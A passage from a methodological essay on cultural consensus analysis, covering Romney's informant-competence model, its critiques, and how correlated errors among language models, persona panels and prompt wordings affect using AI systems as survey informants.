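For true-false questions, this works out as a weighted vote. Romney and colleagues show that each informant's vote counts for

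$$\ln\frac{1+D}{1-D}$$

The first informant's vote has a weight of 2.94, and the other two have weights of 2.20 and 1.73, so together they outweigh the first. If the other two informants had both had a competence of 0.6, their votes would have added up to only 2.77. The first informant's vote would have outweighed theirs, and the probability that the correct answer was "true" would have been 0.54.

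The same arithmetic explains why a few competent informants can be enough. At a competence of 0.7, each additional person who gives an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, so a lead of three votes gives odds of about 180 to 1. At a competence of 0.5, each vote only triples the odds, and it takes a lead of five to pass 99 to 1. Romney and colleagues calculated that settling at least 95 percent of true-false questions with 99 percent confidence takes 23 informants at an average competence of 0.5, 14 at 0.6 and nine at 0.7. These numbers depend heavily on informants reaching their answers independently. If three informants learned an answer from the same mistaken neighbour, their agreement should count for little more than one vote.

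### More informants and the eigenvalue rule

If the model is right, each pair's corrected match rate is the product of the two informants' competences, apart from chance variation. Forty-one informants form 820 pairs, and because of that variation no set of 41 competences will fit all 820 rates exactly. Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to find the competences whose products come closest to the corrected rates, measured by squared error, then check whether the leftover agreement has a pattern.

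Each pattern, or factor, has an eigenvalue that measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If informants share one answer key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second. The 1986 paper required only that it be "several times" larger, but researchers later settled on a ratio of at least three to one. They also check that every informant's loading on the first factor, which estimates competence, is positive and that the average loading is reasonably high.

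To test the method against known answers, Romney and colleagues gave 40 true-false general knowledge questions to 41 students in a student union. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71. The competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. With only four of the students, two good and two poor, it recovered 37.

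Guatemalan beliefs about 27 diseases were a harder test because there was no answer key. When 24 people classified the diseases as contagious or not, the first factor accounted for 69 percent of the variance and the second for 8 percent, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people classified the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23 and 20 percent, and 11 loadings were negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants did not share a coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold, although many writers had treated the distinction as a standard part of Latin American folk medicine.

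A low ratio isn't always evidence against a shared key, though. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane simulated 5,000 surveys in which eight people, each with a competence of 0.6, answered eight questions with three options. All the data satisfied the model's assumptions, yet only 1.2 percent of the surveys reached a ratio of three. They also found the literature unclear about whether the rule applies to the eigenvalues of the agreement table or to the sizes of the fitted factors, which can differ. They suggest simulating surveys of the same size to see what ratio to expect, which seems much better than applying a fixed threshold to every study.

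### Ratings, rankings and guessing habits

The derivation above assumes that a respondent either knows an answer or guesses, so it doesn't work when the respondent ranks eight virtues or rates each from 1 to 10. Romney, Batchelder and Weller (1987), in *Recent Applications of Cultural Consensus Theory*, adapted the method to rankings, and Weller adapted it to numerical ratings the same year. *Cultural consensus theory*, a later guide, distinguishes the formal model, which describes how people answer categorical questions, from an informal version, a set of procedures that gives similar information with fewer assumptions.

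In the informal version, the researcher correlates informants' ratings and factors the table of correlations without correcting for guessing. If three people's ratings correlated at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their loadings would again be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these would estimate how closely each person's ratings follow the shared pattern, not the probability that the person knows an answer. The answer key becomes an average weighted by these loadings. If the three people rated caution 8, 4 and 5, the weighted average would be 5.8, close to the plain average of 5.7. Unlike the formal model, the informal version can't give a probability that its answer is correct.

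Guessing habits can also distort the formal model's estimates. Suppose two informants know nothing and answer "true" 80 percent of the time. They match on 68 percent of the questions, and the formula gives each of them a competence of 0.6. One remedy is to measure agreement by covariance, which measures whether two people's answers vary together from question to question. For these two informants, it would be close to zero. Romney and colleagues recommend comparing both measures' results, because covariance is sensitive to the proportion of "true" answers in the key.

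Newer Bayesian versions estimate more of these quantities at once. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane cite models by Royce Anders, William Batchelder and others for several answer keys (2012), ordered categories (2013) and continuous answers (2014). In the ordered-category model, each item has a shared position on a hidden scale, and informants can differ in how accurately they perceive that position and in how they use the rating categories, which allows for a cautious rater who never gives a 10. The drawbacks of the Bayesian versions are longer computing time and more quantities to estimate from the same answers.

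### Shared errors and outvoted experts

The 41 students got only one answer wrong as a group. Most of them agreed that an actor named Burton had played the title role in the film *Spartacus*. The model assumes that people who don't know an answer will make scattered guesses, so it can't distinguish a popular mistake from knowledge.

The same problem is much more serious in medicine. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, asked 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. The answers easily passed the test for consensus, with an eigenvalue ratio above five and no negative loadings. Eighty-two percent of the informants said evil spirits cause excessive bleeding, and 89 percent said families seek a traditional healer for bleeding caused by spirits. The researchers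 also interviewed 14 professionally trained attendants, none of whom thought spirits cause excessive bleeding.

Defenders of the model reply that it estimates what a group believes, whether or not the belief is true. The false answer was useful here because health workers who want families to get help in time need to know what those families think is happening. This answers the objection as long as researchers keep "culturally correct" separate from "correct". The word "competence" makes that harder, since a woman who rejected the spirit theory would have lowered her competence score.

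The model is especially likely to underestimate experts' competence when they are in the minority. Suppose a group of laypeople give identical answers to a true-false test, and one expert differs from them on 20 percent of the questions. The expert matches each of them 80 percent of the time, so the model gives the laypeople a competence of 1 and the expert 0.6, even if the expert is right every time. Sibley and colleagues avoided this by leaving the trained attendants out when they fitted the model, but this required knowing in advance who the experts were.

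Without that knowledge, a researcher can look for people who agree with each other more than their competences predict. Two experts with competence scores of 0.6 should match on 68 percent of true-false questions, so if they match on all of them, they probably share a separate answer key. The trained attendants in Matlab agreed with each other on 78 percent of the questions, compared with 67 percent for pairs from different groups. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008) identified two cultural models of this bleeding in rural Bangladesh, one associated with traditional attendants and one with trained attendants.

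### Several answer keys

The eigenvalue rule won't reliably reveal a second key. Suppose two groups of equal size each know their own key perfectly, and the keys agree on a proportion $a$ of the true-false questions, where $a$ is more than half. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is then

$$\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the groups agree on 80 percent of the questions, the ratio is 4, every loading is positive, and everyone has a competence of 0.89. The data pass all the usual checks, although no single answer key is right for both groups. The ratio falls below 3 only when the groups disagree on more than a quarter of the questions.

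Outright opposition can produce an even higher ratio. *Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) analysed 19 US Senate votes that a union federation had identified as important to its members. The first factor accounted for 92 percent of the variance and was 25 times the second, because a single factor can represent two opposed camps by giving one of them negative loadings. More than half the loadings were negative, which ruled out a consensus, although the ratio alone would have suggested very strong agreement between Democrats and Republicans.

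Mueller and Veinott's alternative allows several answer keys from the start. Their program assigns informants to groups at random, works out each group's most likely answers, and moves each informant to the group whose answers fit best. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher tries different numbers of groups and chooses among them with a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra groups. Without using party membership, the program found four groups in the Senate, two almost entirely Democratic and two entirely Republican.

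They also reanalysed the Guatemalan data. The informants formed one group on contagion, as Romney and colleagues had found, but two on hot and cold remedies. The two groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about 14. For those 14, one group tended to choose hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other did the reverse.

This makes the hot-cold beliefs look much less random than they did in 1986. However, groups that disagree about nearly every disease on a list will almost inevitably show opposite correlations, so the opposite patterns aren't two separate findings. The better evidence is that the split follows contagion at all, because the program formed the groups without using the contagion answers. But that evidence rests on 14 diseases selected for disagreement and about two dozen informants. Romney and colleagues had also looked for a separate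 culture among the 12 people with positive loadings and found no single factor there. A new sample would be the natural way to settle the question.

### Whether consensus is culture

*Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) objects to consensus analysis itself. The paper uses interviews about food avoidances with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Reasonable-looking changes, such as leaving out the youngest informants or choosing different questions, produced significantly different answer keys. Even random samples from one ethnic group gave keys that varied nearly as much as those from different groups. The informants who scored as most competent also lacked the traits one would expect of experts: more schooling, more central places in social networks, or recognized roles as keepers of tradition.

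Some of this is less damaging than it looks. Leaving out the young changes the group whose shared knowledge is being studied, so the answer key should change too. Aunger also concedes that some of the recoding departed from normal practice. The variation among random samples is a more serious problem, because the method is attractive mainly for the stable answers it is supposed to give from a few people.

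Aunger also argues that consensus is a poor sign of culture, which on this view is whatever people learn from each other. Beliefs about hot and cold foods have passed from person to person since Hippocrates, yet they often fail the consensus test. In a 1990 study by Boster and Weller, Americans, who have no such tradition, classified foods as hot or cold as consistently as people who have one. The Americans apparently relied on how spicy the foods were and how warm people serve them. Roy D'Andrade, whom Aunger cites, noted a similar problem with treating reliable informants as knowledgeable ones. In word-association tests, which have no right answers, people who give the common responses still tend to be more consistent and experienced. The manioc result alone therefore can't show that agreement comes from knowledge.

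Romney defended the model in the same year. According to Horowitz, Romney argued that systematic data and the consensus model together provide "precise, testable, and replicable knowledge" that researchers couldn't otherwise obtain. Romney also found that the Guatemalan informants' competence was related to how many children they had, which suggests that competence reflects experience with illness. Horowitz makes the more modest claim that the estimates describe only the shared part of a culture's knowledge. This accepts Aunger's point about transmission but keeps the method as a measure of shared knowledge. Researchers still have to decide, before the analysis, whose knowledge and which questions to include.

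Horowitz advises researchers to set clear boundaries for the group, sample people with varied backgrounds, and ask about things in the world instead of private opinions. The last recommendation matters most for values. "People here admire courage" can have a shared answer that an informant may not know, but someone who disagrees with "I admire courage" hasn't made a mistake. Romney and colleagues exclude personal preferences from the model for this reason. Applying the model to preferences would still produce a competence score for each person, but the score would measure only how conventional that person's preferences were.

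## Language models as informants in consensus analysis

A consensus analysis starts from a table with one row of answers per informant. In a village study, each row comes from a person who learned about the subject at least partly on their own. With language models, the researcher has to decide what counts as an informant, and that choice determines what agreement between rows measures.

| One informant is | What varies between informants | What their agreement measures |
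|---|---|---|
| A run of one prompt | Random draws | How strongly one system favours its likeliest answer |
| A wording of the prompt | The request | How little the wording matters |
| A persona | The description of the respondent | How little the description matters |
| A prompt language | The language, and the training text in it | How far answers carry over between languages |
| A whole system | Weights (the learned numbers inside a model) and training | What separately built systems have in common |

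Any of these choices can give a fair summary of the rows themselves. If ten systems all answer that Peruvians admire caution, their agreement is a fact about those ten systems, however it came about. Using their answer as evidence about Peru also requires the consensus model's assumption that informants reach their answers independently.

Prompt languages are the least explored of these options. *MAKIEval* (2025) measured how far the foods and other cultural items a language model names stay the same across prompt languages. It called the result cultural consensus but didn't fit a consensus model. The three larger systems scored about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical items. In ChatGPT's answers about food, European languages agreed closely with one another, as did Japanese and Korean. Changing the prompt language evidently changes the answers a good deal, but neighbouring languages aren't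 independent informants.

### When informants share a source

Suppose several informants answer two-option questions from one source, such as the weights of a single language model. Each gives the source's answer with probability $c$ and otherwise guesses. Any two of them agree exactly as often as two informants who each know the correct answer with probability $c$ and otherwise guess, so consensus analysis returns $c$ as their competence and the source's answers as the answer key. No calculation on the agreement table can distinguish informants who know the answers from informants who repeat the same source. If the source is right on 60 percent of the questions and $c$ is 0.95, each informant is right 59.5 percent of the time, but consensus analysis estimates 97.5 percent.

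Separate systems have different weights but overlapping training texts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 systems on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Among 349 systems on another, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate systems, which suggests that errors may become more correlated as systems improve.

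Shared mistakes inflate estimates of competence. Suppose two systems each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly, independently of each other. If they choose the same wrong answer only as often as chance predicts when both are wrong, the consensus formula gives each a competence of 0.33, which is correct. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, the formula gives 0.45.

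Company names are a poor guide to whether models are independent informants. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, but found that the two models gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. A study that treated them as separate informants would in effect count one informant twice.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of votes. Nine language models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators served as the truth. The nine systems' errors had an average correlation $\bar\phi$ of 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts $k$ correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

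$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

These nine systems provide 2.2 effective votes. Adding more systems with the same average correlation could not raise that number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Human panels provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, but the comparison is rough because Kohli's estimate treats annotators as interchangeable.

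Rewording the prompt, reversing the answer labels and raising the temperature didn't help, as the number stayed at about 2.2. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Systems from the same company were only slightly more correlated than others, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method, which is closely related to consensus analysis and estimates the judges' error rates and the right answers together, without an answer key. It was right on 70.7 percent of the pairs, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0 percent. Weighting informants by estimated competence therefore doesn't correct shared errors, because those errors also distort the weights.

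Some of these errors may reflect a different convention, which in consensus analysis would be a second answer key. The systems overused "contradiction", which accounted for half of the confusions on items that all nine got wrong, and annotators disagreed among themselves on many of the pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the nine systems still provided only 2.7 effective votes. Shared errors also weaken voting on questions of fact. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 systems voting together scored 84 percent, while the best single system scored 91 percent. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one system answered correctly, but the systems that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and could outvote it.

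### Four personas on one set of weights

Persona panels are an especially clear case because all the informants run on the same weights. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCA, which shifts a language model's moral choices toward those of a given country. It uses four persona prompts per country, with descriptions drawn from the World Values Survey, to represent a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and an average citizen. Each persona chooses whom to spare in 310 dilemmas about unavoidable crashes.

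To check whether the personas formed a coherent panel, Dao-Sy and colleagues treated them as informants in a consensus analysis of 20 countries.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two personas | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Median ratio of first to second eigenvalue | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Countries with a ratio above 3 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dilemmas on which the four personas split | 8.9% | 10.9% |

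An agreement of 0.952 on two-option questions gives a product of competences of 2 × 0.952 − 1 = 0.904, and its square root gives a competence of about 0.95. This estimate would be the same even if the language model had every country's preferences wrong. A panel this small also passes the eigenvalue threshold easily. If every pair of four informants agrees at the same rate on two-option questions, the ratio reaches 3 once that rate is two thirds.

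A good fit to the consensus model also does not show that the answers came from independent informants, because one set of weights can produce data that look like those from four knowledgeable people. Four independent informants with a competence of 0.95 would split on about 9.5 percent of the questions, close to the 8.9 percent observed for Qwen2.5-7B.

Other results in the paper suggest that much of the agreement comes from the language model. The four American personas share the same descriptions for eight of ten values and differ only in age, national pride and attitude to contested moral acts. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave DISCA the profiles of a different, randomly chosen country, its distance from the target country's human preferences barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B (from 0.356 to 0.357) and rose modestly for Qwen2.5-14B (from 0.395 to 0.412). With either model, the correct profiles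 did better in only about half the countries. A country's adjusted preferences were also no closer to those of its own people than to those of people from a randomly assigned country.

Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that the personas share a language model and that these tests don't show the profiles to be faithful portraits. Their main result, that DISCA brought all seven systems they tested closer to human preferences, doesn't depend on the consensus check. They correctly read the check as evidence that the personas share one consensus instead of holding four unrelated views, but it can't show whose consensus that is. A panel of four personas from four different countries would be a useful control. If its eigenvalue ratio were also above 20, the ratio would reflect Qwen and not any country. Two other results suggest that the consensus comes from the model. Personas changed CHOIR's free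 lists much less than switching systems did, and the simulated card sorters all produced the same piles.

### How much similarity the prompt alone produces

Respondents can give very similar answers without thinking alike. The best-known evidence that language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared them by the similarity of their embeddings. The paper covers 25 of the models in detail. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

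Random pairs of responses usually answer different prompts, so they have no topic in common. They scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which made these figures look dramatic by comparison. In the revised text of *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues describe this comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. The responses in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after allowing for the shared prompt, but the effect is much smaller than it appeared in the first comparison.

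It is unknown whether people would agree with each other as much as language models do. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 systems, 80.5 percent used a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might also choose it often. They also ran a small pilot with human writers recruited online, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Anyone who wants a human baseline for a consensus study now faces the same problem.

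Telling the language models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, in an attempt to increase variety, spread the embeddings out considerably. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically reliable. Using different prompts as separate informants can therefore produce rows that look varied while the ideas in them stay much the same.

### Ten systems, six wordings and a values survey

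Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied consensus analysis to both people and language models. They took World Values Survey answers from 10 countries in 12 domains and put the same questions to 10 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model received six wordings at temperature zero, which gave 60 rows per country. Most wordings asked how someone from the country would answer, and one told the model that it was a citizen responding to a survey.

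They fitted the human and machine rows separately and compared the two fits with two numbers. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two answer keys agree, after rounding each key to the nearest answer option. The difference in variance explained compares how much of the agreement the first factor accounts for:

$$\Delta_{VE} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}\right)_{\text{language models}} - \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}\right)_{\text{people}}$$

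Here the $\lambda$s are the eigenvalues of each group's agreement table. A positive difference means the language models' answers follow a single pattern more closely than people's do. Pothugunta and Lalor averaged the results over five ethnically varied countries (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States) and five more uniform ones (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands).

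| Domain | Varied: consistency | Varied: $\Delta_{VE}$ | Uniform: consistency | Uniform: $\Delta_{VE}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | +0.17 | 0.80 | +0.18 |
| Perceptions of corruption | 0.80 | +0.23 | 0.88 | +0.12 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Perceptions of science and technology | 0.36 | +0.20 | 0.48 | +0.15 |

Pothugunta and Lalor name three patterns. In consensus inflation, the language models give the same answers as people but agree on them more strongly, as with religion and corruption. In a consensus gap, the models have no coherent consensus where people have one, as with happiness in the uniform countries. In a heterogeneity gap, the models agree with one another more than people do, but on different answers, as with science.

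The term "inflation" is questionable, because language models would agree with one another more than survey respondents do even if every model predicted perfectly. The respondents answered for themselves, while the models mostly predicted how someone from the country would answer. Sixty Peruvians asked to predict a typical compatriot's answers would also agree more than sixty Peruvians asked for their own. To show that language models flatten human variety, a study would need to compare them with people making the same prediction.

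Counting each system six times also raises the machine figure somewhat. Suppose answers from different systems correlate at 0.3 and answers to different wordings from one system correlate at 0.9. The first factor then accounts for 36 percent of the variance in the 60 rows, compared with 31 percent if all 60 rows came from different systems. This difference of 0.05 is as large as the published difference in some other domains, such as social values in the varied countries, but it is too small to explain the 0.23 difference for corruption.

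Pothugunta and Lalor partly addressed this by fitting the consensus model to each wording separately, so that each system contributed one row. Domain and type of country still mattered more than wording, although wording noticeably changed the results for the uniform countries. They also fitted the model to each system's six wordings separately and generally found stronger consensus in larger systems. Since all six rows come from one respondent, this shows that larger systems answer more consistently across wordings, not that they know more about a culture.

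Pothugunta and Lalor also analyzed people and language models together to measure how well each model matched the human consensus. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including happiness, migration and political participation, but some models scored above the human average in other domains. The researchers warn that a high score means closeness to the majority, not better cultural knowledge. A model asked for a typical answer should come closer to the majority than most individuals do.

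Their competence scores also differ from the probabilities in the original consensus model. They divided the absolute value of each informant's loading by the 99th percentile of all the loadings. Sixty informants whose answers correlated at only 0.1 with one another would therefore each score 1. An informant who consistently opposed the majority could also score highly, because taking the absolute value removes the sign that would reveal the opposition.

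The questions in this domain offer a simpler explanation for the happiness result than a failure of cultural understanding. They ask how often the respondent's family went without food, medicine, a cash income or safe shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Each family has its own answer, so there is no shared answer key for an informant to know. People in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands presumably agree because most of them answer "never". Happiness was also the only domain in which variance explained differed significantly between the two groups of countries after correction for multiple tests, and wealth could explain that difference as easily as ethnic diversity.

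The consistency scores are coarse because they are based on few questions. With the five questions listed for corruption, a score of 0.88 over five countries means 22 matches out of 25. The low score for science may partly reflect its answer scale. Science questions have ten answer options and corruption questions have four, so there are many more possible mismatches for science, and a difference of one point counts as a complete mismatch.

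### Countries as rows

The consensus studies above use agreement mainly to find shared answers, but agreement can also be the thing under study. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), a position paper, argued that evaluations should test whether AI systems are aware of how cultures vary, as well as whether they know facts about each one. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, developed a measurement along these lines, covering eight language models, 170 countries and nine cultural domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

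*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the procedure. For each domain, the researchers asked a language model the same question about all 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every answer on a full list. Each country's row of probabilities is in effect one model's description of that country. The researchers then calculated how similar each pair of countries was.

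Two numbers describe the resulting similarity matrix. Effective rank counts how many distinct patterns it contains. In the usual definition, each eigenvalue is divided by their total to give a share $p_i$, and

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four countries all give the same answers, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 1. If they form two pairs, with identical answers within each pair and nothing in common between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 2. If no two countries resemble each other, the effective rank is 4. The spectral gap ratio measures how far the countries agree overall, so it is high when they all answer alike and low when each answers differently.

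Together, the two numbers sort domains into four types.

| | Much agreement between countries | Little agreement between countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Few patterns** | House numbers: similar everywhere | Religion: a few large blocs |
| **Many patterns** | Food: shared staples with regional variations | Currency: nearly every country has its own |

All eight language models grouped national dishes with currency as country-specific. The researchers conclude that the models have learned national dishes as separate labels, without the shared ingredients and regional similarities that connect them. That may well be right, but the human data are weak evidence for it. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and according to MBZUAI, they also placed national dishes near currency at the country-specific end. This ranking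 can't show whether people see clusters of similar cuisines. A better test would ask people which countries' dishes resemble each other.

Newer instruction-tuned systems came closer to the human rankings than older ones, but size made little difference. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version scored highest, ahead of the 70-billion version, and Gemma's 2- and 9-billion versions were about equal. GPT-2, a much older and smaller system, treated all countries as alike in every domain.

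The researchers also tested whether the measure predicts performance on a practical task. In 1,200 conversations, six systems recommended recipes to simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. The Llama systems, which had scored well on cultural structure, asked better questions and recommended more suitable recipes. Gemma did worse despite its strength on factual benchmarks. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of conversations and found the recipes repetitive, but their rankings were similar to the automated judge's. Six systems are too few to establish a general link, and all the prompts were in English. Still, few studies of elicited structure test it against behaviour on another task.

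### Consensus as an analogy and as a tool

Some studies borrow the idea of cultural consensus without fitting the consensus model. *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus* (Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues, 2024), an early example with language models, tests whether people can infer what a stranger knows from a short stretch of speech. Visitors to a language museum had described sports for 30 to 60 seconds, some as self-rated experts and some as novices. In each trial, 64 adults and two OpenAI models read three transcripts and judged whether the third speaker was more like the first or the second. This is an anchored triad test with speakers as the items.

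GPT-4 matched expert with expert and novice with novice 58 percent of the time. People did so 54 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 50 percent, which is the chance rate. GPT-4 and people also tended to succeed on the same items, with a correlation of 0.61. Both models are long out of date, but the correlation is still a reminder that a language model and a group of people can agree because the same clues in the material guide or mislead both.

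Machine learning researchers have also extended the consensus model itself. Pothugunta and Lalor mention a 2023 system by Ian Van Buskirk, Aaron Clauset and Daniel Larremore that applies it to data associating first names with genders. Newer versions learn how an item's position in an embedding space relates to what one or more groups of respondents believe about it, and use this to predict beliefs about items nobody rated. Researchers have tested them on perceptions of risk, leadership and the healthiness of foods. In these versions people remain the informants, and the neural network supplies only background information about the items, so shared weights are much less of a problem.

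### Making agreement informative

The easiest case is a study of the systems themselves, because the question is how they rate things and they don't need to be independent sources of truth. *Cultura Ignota*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini with people from several continents on how good, powerful and active they rate each term. The systems' ratings differed from those of every human culture in the comparison. This kind of study still needs comparable human data, and the human ratings here date from 1980 to 2015, so some of the gap may come from changes since then.

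A researcher could have each system answer several wordings of a question many times, combine those answers into one row per system, and report agreement among runs, among wordings and among systems separately. Repeated runs are still worth collecting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among runs of one system can be a better guide to when its answer is correct than agreement among several systems, even though the single system repeats its mistakes and is less accurate overall.

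The choice of systems should depend on how their errors are related. Douven (2026) argues in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that a useful crowd needs weakly correlated errors, not just varied estimates. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied but may not make their errors less correlated. By Kohli's formula, cutting the average correlation among nine systems from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5, while adding a hundred more systems at 0.39 would raise them to no more than 2.6.

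To estimate that correlation, the researcher needs some questions with known answers from the same domain. Suppose a new survey of Peruvians has asked about 40 traits, including caution, and its results are not yet public. The researcher asks the systems all 40 questions but looks at the survey results for only 20, including some traits on which a common stereotype of Peruvians is wrong. If the systems agree just as firmly on the stereotypes as on the correct answers, their agreement on the remaining 20 is little evidence that they are right. If firm agreement usually goes with correct answers, the researcher can use it to estimate the remaining results, then check those estimates against the rest of the survey.

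Changing the country's name is an easier check. If the systems agree that Peruvians admire caution and agree just as strongly about Japan, Germany and an invented country, they are probably giving a default answer. A result that changes with the country could still come from a stereotype, so passing this check doesn't establish the claim about Peru. The researcher should also ask a group of Peruvians to predict other Peruvians' answers under the same instructions. Their level of agreement would show how much consensus to expect from informed predictions.

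## Whether different tasks recover the same structure

Informants can agree with each other on each task even when the tasks give different results. For example, ten language models might all put obedience with loyalty in a pile sort and all separate the two in a triad test. But if one respondent sorts, compares and rates the eight virtues and all three tasks give roughly the same map, the map probably depends on more than the task. Anthropologists came to this kind of test by arguing over whether their analyses described how anyone thought.

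### God's truth or hocus-pocus

In 1964 Robbins Burling asked whether componential analysis was God's truth or hocus-pocus. The method requires only that each term differ from every other term by at least one feature. Burling knew of nobody who had considered how many analyses of the same terms would meet that requirement. The more analyses that meet it, the less reason we have to think that informants use the one an anthropologist publishes.

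The eight virtues show how quickly the alternatives multiply. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, one per virtue, as in Conklin's analysis of the Hanunóo pronouns. There are 840 ways to match virtues to combinations, not counting those that differ only in the order or labels of the features. There are also 135,135 ways to arrange the virtues in a tree that splits in two at every branch. Most of these would look absurd, but the formal requirement doesn't exclude them. (Burling still granted the method a "limited but real value".)

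Boster recounts that Goodenough chose between analyses by acting as his own informant and rejecting those that felt wrong. The equivalent for a language model would be to show it a finished map and ask whether the map looks right. Its answer would be weak evidence, because it can write a plausible defence of almost any arrangement.

Another worry was that ethnographers were connecting answers that their informants had never connected. An informant may say that a white pine is a kind of pine, a pine is a kind of evergreen, and an evergreen is a kind of tree. Boster cites Randall's 1976 objection to building a four-level taxonomy from such answers. People can say that chickens eat worms, humans eat chickens, and worms eat humans without having any concept of levels in a food chain. Connected answers sometimes contradict each other, as when people count scrub oaks as oaks and oaks as trees,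 yet call the scrub oak a shrub. The same caution applies when a language model answers each question in a separate prompt, because only the researcher connects the answers.

Romney and D'Andrade's 1964 triad test avoided much of this difficulty because the students' choices could have contradicted either of the rival analyses of kin terms. When Romney and D'Andrade scaled the choices, the map's three dimensions also matched the three distinctions in their own analysis: whether terms are reciprocal, how many generations apart the relatives are, and whether they are in the direct line. A researcher who names a map's dimensions only after drawing it has made no prediction that the map could contradict.

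### Geertz's objection

Clifford Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, argued that the whole school was wrong to locate culture in people's minds. If culture consists of mental structures, anthropologists will argue endlessly about whether their tables and trees reflect those structures or are only "clever simulations" of them. For Geertz, culture consists of the public, shared meanings by which people recognize an act as a wink, a theft or an insult, and anthropologists have to study it in use.

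Geertz's main example is a raid in Morocco in 1912. Robbers had looted the shop of a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Under a traditional trade pact, Cohen was entitled to compensation, so he and allied tribesmen seized the robbers' herds. The robbers' tribe recognized the claim and agreed to pay 500 sheep. French officers, who had banned the pact, then took Cohen for a spy, jailed him and confiscated the sheep. A pile sort might show that local people distinguish compensation from theft, but it wouldn't explain how they recognized this raid as a claim for compensation or why the French didn't.

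The objection is to treating formal order as proof, not to elicitation itself, since Geertz lists eliciting kin terms among an ethnographer's ordinary jobs. A cultural description needs some coherence, but Geertz warns that there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story".

Geertz's remark is about the coherence of an anthropologist's account, which the author can always improve. Agreement between separately collected sets of answers is harder to produce through arrangement alone, so comparing tasks answers part of his objection. It doesn't answer the rest, because sorting, rating and triad tasks all present words outside the situations in which people use them. Agreement between such tasks would show a stable way of answering questions about words. Linking it to conduct requires separate evidence.

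### Thirty tools and reptiles

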